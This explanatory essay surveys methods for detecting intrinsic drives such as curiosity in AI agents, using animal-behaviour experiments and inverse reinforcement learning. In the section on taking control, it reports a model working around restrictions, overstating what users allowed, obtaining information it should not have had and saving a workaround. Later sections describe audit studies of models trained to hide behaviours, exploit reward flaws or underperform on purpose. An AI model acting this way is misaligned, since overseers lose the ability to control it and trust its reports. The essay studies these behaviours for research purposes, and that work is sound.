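Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore through chance variation in their outputs, not out of curiosity. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and keep what it has learned beyond the current conversation. In open-ended work, it must also come up with its own questions.

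An agent studying a new material might test many random ideas and record each failure. A curious agent would instead compare the predictions of rival theories and run the experiment most likely to distinguish between them.

These criteria concern how an agent works, so an agent can succeed in a game without meeting them. They are also stricter in one respect than the definition of a drive, which an agent would meet by giving up reward to explore during a single game, even if it forgot everything afterwards. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model could meet some of their requirements within its current context, without changing its weights.

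### Agents left without a task

One way to look for curiosity is to observe an agent that has no instructions. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let the small model Qwen3-4B set its own tasks. It could read and write files and keep notes between sessions.

The agent explored its folders only when its standing instructions encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly. When it could choose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs to recognize square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. When the agent forgot to record that it had finished a task, it sometimes set itself the same one again.

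This agent explored because it had been told to, and it chose familiar exercises when it had no task. But the model is far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers described its behaviour without measuring it. A larger model might choose more interesting projects, but those choices could also reflect its training data. A better test of curiosity would be to give the agent a folder of files unlike anything in that data, without ever mentioning exploration.

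### Paying to enter a room

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested whether three Claude models would give something up to get what they liked. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness.

The models then moved around a virtual space with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. In some sessions, movement was free. In others, the model had 200 coins, and after it had read four letters, entering the favourite room began to cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism 2. In a third version, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the room of criticism.

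The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room over ten sessions. A model that read equally from all four rooms would have a share of 25 per cent.

| Model | Free movement | Favourite room cost the most | Favourite room paid the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

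Opus 4 kept much of its preference when the room cost more, while Sonnet 4 lost nearly all of its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hardly any preference to begin with.

These shares overstate how much the models paid, because they include the four letters each model read before the prices began. Sonnet 4 read an average of 3.8 letters in its favourite room when entry was expensive, so it could have read most of them for free. A model already inside could also keep reading without paying again. In one session, Opus 4 read four letters in its favourite room and finished with 198 of its 200 coins, so it never paid the 20-coin price.

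The coins also had no use except to open doors, so a model that spent them gave up nothing it was known to want. Munuera's participants, by contrast, gave up a chance of real money to have a choice. The models also managed their coins badly. Opus 4 sometimes acted as though it had run out when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 did not understand that it could keep reading after paying once.

A liking for certain topics is a weaker explanation for the sessions in which rooms paid coins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went in and out of the room of criticism even after it had stopped reading letters, and collected an average of 1,150 coins. Opus 4 did something similar in a few sessions, but in another it stayed in the hallway rather than visit rooms just for the money. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, and the models may have treated them as a score to increase, as players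 of a game usually do.

A stricter version would let the model spend coins on something it had already worked for, such as hints for a task it had to finish. If the model still spent coins to discuss consciousness and then did worse on the task, its lower score would be a measurable loss.

Opus 4 also spent much of its time pausing between letters to reflect and write about what it had read. It described these pauses as more rewarding than reading. The program offered waiting as an action and regularly prompted the model for diary entries, so the design may partly explain the pauses. Removing the diary would show how often the model still paused.

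### Taking control to finish a task

Experiments with invented coins or prizes leave some doubt about how models behave in real work. Anthropic uses an automated system to monitor its staff's use of its models. In September 2026, it reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had allowed.

Anthropic concluded that the model took these actions to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. The monitoring found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. In a separate incident during outside testing, the model obtained information it should not have had, but used it only to complete its task and changed nothing elsewhere.

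This is what one would expect if the model valued control only as a means to other ends. A model that valued control for its own sake might also seek access that its task did not require, or keep access after finishing. In one case, a near-final version saved a workaround for future use. This does not show that it valued control for its own sake either, because the workaround could help with later tasks.

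Finishing tasks does not rule out a desire for control, because a model that wanted control would often have to finish tasks to keep it. A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive either. Mythos 5.1 is better than most earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Some of this behaviour may have come from training. Anthropic found that some training tasks on computers had accidentally rewarded the model for getting past barriers, and that the model also got past barriers in tasks without this flaw. The company removed the faulty tasks from future training. If later models work around restrictions less often, the accidental reward was a likely cause of the behaviour, although other changes in training could also explain the decrease.

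## How to detect a drive beyond the reward

Anthropic could search its own training tasks for the cause of its model's workarounds. Outside researchers usually have only the finished agent, so they have to infer what it values from its choices.

In an invented example of such an experiment, an agent earns points by sorting lists, and its training rewarded it only for points. On each trial, it chooses between a short list and a long one. Both are worth 100 points and take the same time, but the long list takes more steps. The agent never makes a mistake on either. In 400 independent trials, it picks the long list 224 times, or 56 per cent.

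### Equal pay

An agent that valued only points would have no reason to prefer either list. If it chose at random, its share of long lists would vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The observed share is 2.4 standard errors above 50 per cent, and random choice would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 2 per cent of the time.

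When the options give equal reward, a difference in reward can't explain the agent's choice, but the agent also gives up no reward by making it. An agent with no preference still has to pick one, and any small bias can decide which.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the choices came from 20 sessions of 20, and choices within a session had a correlation of 0.1 because the agent tended to repeat itself. The 400 choices would then carry as much information as about 138 independent ones (400/(1 + 19 × 0.1)), and the result would be only 1.4 standard errors above chance.

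Even a reliable preference may be an accident of one training run. To find out, the experimenter would have to train several agents in the same way from different random starting points.

### No later use

The agent may choose long lists because they are good practice or because work with higher rewards used to follow them. The experimenter can remove both reasons by making a trial the last one and telling the agent so, as in the one-choice games of the Horizon Task. A test of curiosity should offer information that arrives too late to use, and a test of control should add an option that the agent would never take.

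This rules out instrumental value only if the agent has learned that nothing comes after the last trial. In training there was nearly always another trial, so the agent may be following a rule that used to work. The experimenter can check by offering it a trade of 20 points now for 50 on the next trial. An agent that accepts on ordinary trials and refuses on the last one is taking the deadline into account. If it still prefers the long list on the last trial, a failure to account for the deadline is unlikely to be the reason.

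### What the agent will give up

The experimenter can put a price on the preference by lowering the pay for long lists until the agent chooses both kinds equally often. Suppose this happens when the long list pays 97 points, or 3 per cent less. A common model of noisy choice is

P(long list) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(v − c)))

Here c is the cut in reward for choosing the longer list and v is how much the agent values that list, both in points, while k measures how strongly points affect its choices. The agent is indifferent when c is 3, so v is 3. It chooses the longer list 56 per cent of the time when the rewards are equal, which, with v at 3, gives a k of about 0.08.

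| Pay cut for the long list | Agent that values long lists at 3 points | Agent that values only points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 56% | 50% |
| 3 points | 50% | 44% |
| 10 points | 36% | 31% |
| 30 points | 10% | 8% |

Both agents make noisy choices and sometimes choose the list with the lower reward, so doing this occasionally is not enough to show a drive. How much reward an agent would give up is also uncertain. Even if the experimenter knew k exactly, the 400 trials with equal rewards would be compatible with any value of v from about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

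Researchers who study animal welfare use a similar method. They make a resource harder to get and plot how much of it the animal still takes, which gives a demand curve. In an experiment Baldwin reported in 1979, pigs kept the lights on 72 per cent of the time when they had a switch, but only 0.5 per cent of the time when they had to hold their snouts in a beam. The switch had made light seem much more important to them than it was. Rats, by contrast, lifted a door weighing 83 per cent of their body weight to rest on a solid floor, though they had lived on grid floors for more than six months.

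The steepness of a demand curve is its elasticity, the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in the work required to get it. If an animal makes 5 per cent fewer visits to a nest box when each visit takes 50 per cent more work, the elasticity is −0.1, which suggests that the nest box matters a lot to it.

Demand for a resource can look weak if the animal also gets it freely outside the test. An agent that sorts long lists all day between trials may have little reason to give something up to sort another. What it gives up must also be something it values, unlike the coins in Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms. The experimenter can't ask for extra effort instead, because the agent may like effort.

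### Ending the reward

An experimenter can stop the reward or make it worthless. In a devaluation test, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets eats pellets until it no longer wants them, and then gets access to the lever. If it keeps pressing, it is probably not doing so because it wants a pellet now. It may like pressing, or it may press out of habit.

A new task can help separate these explanations, because a liking for effort is more likely than a habit to carry over to it. For example, the sorting agent could choose between short and long calculations, neither of which earns points.

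As with the lever that stops giving pellets, persistence is good evidence only if the agent is still learning and a comparison agent that values only points gives up under the same conditions. The choice should also include another option of small value, because when neither list earns any points, the agent loses nothing by choosing the long one.

### Comparing stages of training

Repeating the test on checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training, shows when a preference appeared. But the share of long lists can rise even if the agent's liking for them stays the same. If v stays at 3 but k grows from 0.02 to 0.08 because later checkpoints respond more consistently to what they value, the share rises from 51.5 to 56 per cent. Comparing how much reward each checkpoint will give up for a long list avoids this problem.

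Later checkpoints also differ in ability and in how well they understand the question. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint in the same way, except that only one copy would get extra reward for long lists. If only that copy later gave up points for long lists, the extra reward would be the likely cause.

### Position, wording, payoffs and habit

Ordinary biases could produce the entire invented result. Suppose the long list appeared on the left in 300 of the 400 trials, and the agent picked the left side 62 per cent of the time regardless of which list was there. It would pick the long list 0.62 × 300 + 0.38 × 100 = 224 times on average. Showing each list equally often on each side would reduce the expected number to 200. Tagliabue and Dung guarded against such biases by randomly assigning topics to rooms in each session and shuffling the letters.

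Wording matters most for language models. If the experimenter used ten descriptions of the task equally often, and the model chose the long list 80 per cent of the time with two of them and 50 per cent with the other eight, the average would also be 56 per cent. The model might be reacting to a word in those two descriptions, such as "thorough". In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models 42 statements about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, then changed the prompts in ways that should not have affected the answers, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. The models' ratings were generally inconsistent across these changes.

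An agent can also be wrong about the payoffs. If it valued only points but believed that long lists paid about 3 per cent more than they did, it would give up as many points as an agent that liked long lists. To test for this, the experimenter could offer tickets that pay what each list pays, with no sorting to do. An agent that still prefers the ticket for the long list has misjudged the pay. Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a similar method to separate the value of a decision from the value of the gamble that came with it.

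To test whether an agent chooses long lists out of habit, the experimenter can make it sort only short lists for a while, with the reward unchanged. A habit should shift towards short lists, while a liking for long ones should survive and might even grow after a period without them.

### Working backwards from behaviour

These tests all start from a guess about what the agent might value. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from a record of behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes three ways to do this and suggests that such methods could reveal what reward a natural system maximizes. It also identifies the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal,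 as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved exactly which rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. Some of these rewards differ in whether the agent values effort. Suppose a rat with a discount factor of 0.9 presses a lever and eats the pellet one step later.

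| What the rat values | Press | Pellet | Pressing, then eating | Eating from a free dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| Food and pressing | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the lever is the only source of food, a rat with either set of values will press it, and pressing is worth 0.9 to both. The second row adds a potential of 0.2 to the state in which a pellet is waiting, and this kind of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Only a free dish of food distinguishes the two rats, because the one that values food alone will eat from the dish and the other will keep pressing. Jensen's experiment therefore needed the dish, since even years of watching rats without one could not have shown which values they had.

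Chance creates another ambiguity. A gambler who values winning at 1 and one who values playing at 0.5 will behave alike at a machine that pays out half the time. If the odds fall to one in ten, a turn is worth 0.1 to the first gambler but still 0.5 to the second. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity can leave an inferred reward almost completely unconstrained in a new environment where actions have different results. They suggest reducing it by combining behaviour from several environments.

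An engineer who only wants a robot to copy some behaviour can often ignore this problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward with the same best policies as the true one is good enough for that purpose. But someone looking for a drive needs to know which of those rewards the agent has.

The method also has to assume how rewards lead to choices, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. If a researcher assumed that GPT-5 kept brewing the same potion because that choice brought the most reward each time, the method would infer a strong liking for that potion, even though habit would explain the record equally well.

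### Mice in a maze

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), inferred rewards from the behavior of mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point, while ten others were not thirsty and had no water in the maze. The researchers assumed that the reward at each place was a weighted sum of a few maps, and that the weights changed during each trip into the maze.

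For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water and another with a high reward at home. Water was the most rewarding place at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other mice also had a home map, and a second map that the researchers called "explore". In that map, many places had some reward, home had very little, and a place just outside it had a lot.

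This map may describe curiosity, but it would also fit a mouse that wanted exercise or was looking for food. The map gives a place the same value whether or not the mouse has just been there, whereas curiosity should depend on what the mouse has already seen. The researchers also left out each mouse's first 25 or so trips, when it had the most to learn.

Later models address some of these limits. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let rewards depend on where an animal had recently been, and their model explained behaviour better than models without that history. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits a model with several distinct intentions to the same trips that Ashwood and colleagues used. Comparing how well these models predict movement can help researchers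 choose between them, but not between rewards that predict the same movements.

Brain recordings provide a partly independent check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward. The inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine levels in part of the striatum, so they accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine there.

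### Fruit flies and twenty built-in drives

Researchers can also build agents with known drives and see which behaves most like an animal. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated fruit fly that chose among seven actions, such as turning left or grooming. They trained it with 20 intrinsic rewards, one at a time, and no external reward, then compared the resulting agents with nine real flies that had walked on a ball in darkness.

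In the real flies, activity in one brain region partly predicted whether a turn 8 to 15 seconds later would be left or right. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tried to make the same prediction from each agent's neural network. They also tried predicting turns from recent movement alone, since a fly that always circles left is easy to predict without looking at its brain.

| Fly or agent | Accuracy from brain or network activity | Accuracy from recent movement |
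|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Agent trained with DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Agent trained with Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", rewards an agent for developing several skills that lead to distinguishable situations, while keeping its actions varied. The researchers judged it the best match to the flies. The agents' network activity predicted their turns better than their movements did, by about the same ratio as in the flies. Like the flies, the agents also differed in how much they favoured left or right turns. With Never Give Up, a curiosity method, network activity predicted turns with an accuracy closer to that of the flies' brain activity, but no better than the agents' movements did.

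Average behaviour was a poor guide to drives, because some agents, including untrained ones, had about the same average turning bias as the flies but did not reproduce the flies' individual differences. With nine of the 20 drives, agents never turned or turned only one way in at least some sessions.

The match is suggestive evidence about how flies explore, but it doesn't show that they value diversity for its own sake. Each DIAYN agent kept one skill for a whole 30-minute session, which may have made its turns easier to predict. The only comparison agent trained on an external reward learned to navigate by odour. A fly that wandered because wandering usually leads to food could behave much like one with a drive to explore. An experimenter would have to change what exploring leads to in order to tell the two apart.

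### Planting a known drive

A null result is informative only if the test would have detected a drive had one existed. Ashwood and colleagues first tried their method on 200 simulated trips across a small grid, using rewards they had set themselves, and accurately recovered the home and water maps.

For the sorting agent, the experimenter could train some copies with a bonus of 0, 3 or 10 points for each long list. A colleague who didn't know which copies had which bonus would measure how many points each copy would give up for a long list. The results should be near 0, 3 and 10. The copies without a bonus would show how often the test finds a drive that isn't there.

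Planted drives also show how many trials are needed. If an agent picks long lists 56 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of experiments with 400 trials would produce a significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting that preference in nine out of ten experiments would take about 730 trials per experiment.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to admit it. Another language model then questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the tested model to continue as raw text.

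Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all the tools, the success rate averaged 51 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22 per cent for the hardest. Planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly recognizable part of the model, so a drive that emerges gradually during ordinary training may be even harder to find.

### Looking inside the agent

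Measuring activity inside an agent's network can help separate explanations that predict the same choice. If a probe showed that the sorting agent expected more points from long lists just before choosing them, a misjudged reward would explain the choice better than a liking for effort. That evidence would only be a correlation, though, like the emotion patterns that went with Claude's preferences.

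Steering tests what a pattern in the network's activity causes by adding or removing that pattern. Suppose the experimenter suppressed the pattern for expected reward and the preference for long lists disappeared, while suppressing random patterns of the same size had no such effect. The preference would then seem to depend on expected reward. If the preference survived while the agent became less sensitive to real differences in reward, a separate drive would be more plausible.

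Steering can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering models towards honesty reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Other internal tools helped with some models. In one version of a model that secretly opposed AI regulation, the investigator detected the opposition in 1 of 16 attempts without internal tools and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognizable features. But on the models with the strongest training against confession, internal tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

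Human investigators have had mixed results too. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators could not tell from conversation alone which models were deliberately underperforming.

A method from November 2026 uses further training to look for hidden tendencies. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. Their measure is

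recovered share = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

A model that already has a tendency should need fewer weight changes to show it openly. One open Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When 5 per cent of the weights could change, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model. The method also distinguished five small models with planted behaviours from their controls, which ten prompting tricks had failed to do.

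To test whether a model likes effort, researchers could train one copy of it on examples of choosing laborious tasks and another on examples of choosing easy ones. If the first copy learned faster, that would suggest the model already tended to choose effort, but it would not show whether the model would give up reward for it. Effort may also be hard to detect, since laziness was the hardest of the five planted behaviours to bring out, even in the model that had it.

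### Models that recognize the experiment

Unlike rats and maze-running agents, a language model may recognize an artificial choice as a test and pick the option it predicts the researcher hopes to see. To check for this, the researcher could ask separate copies of the model which option the researcher expects, then write versions of the task that reverse this expectation. If the model's choices also reverse, they probably reflect its guess about the researcher's expectations. The researcher could also place the same choice inside a long, realistic job, where a tedious method and a quick one give the same result.

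A model may also have read about contrafreeloading, the preference for choice and the experiments on them. It could then reproduce the usual findings without having any of the drives. Renaming the tasks won't help much if their structure is familiar. Researchers would learn more by looking for a preference that the published results don't predict. For example, they could train two copies of the model on unfamiliar kinds of work, reward each copy for a different kind, and then test both without reward. If each copy gave something up to do the kind of work that had earned it reward, a shared memory of the literature couldn't explain the difference between them.

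Training also affects what models report about themselves. Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the commercial models they tried for their questionnaire refused to answer as much as 80 to 100 per cent of the time, so they chose others that had not been explicitly trained to avoid such self-reports. They point out that if training rewards a model for denying feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none, and that the same applies to a model trained to say it suffers. By the same reasoning, if a model is trained to describe itself as curious, that description is not evidence that it is.

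Finally, a language model may not value points offered in a prompt. Researchers who can train the model could address this by rewarding it for earning points over many tasks before the test. They would then know one thing the model had learned to pursue, and could measure how many points it would give up for a longer list.
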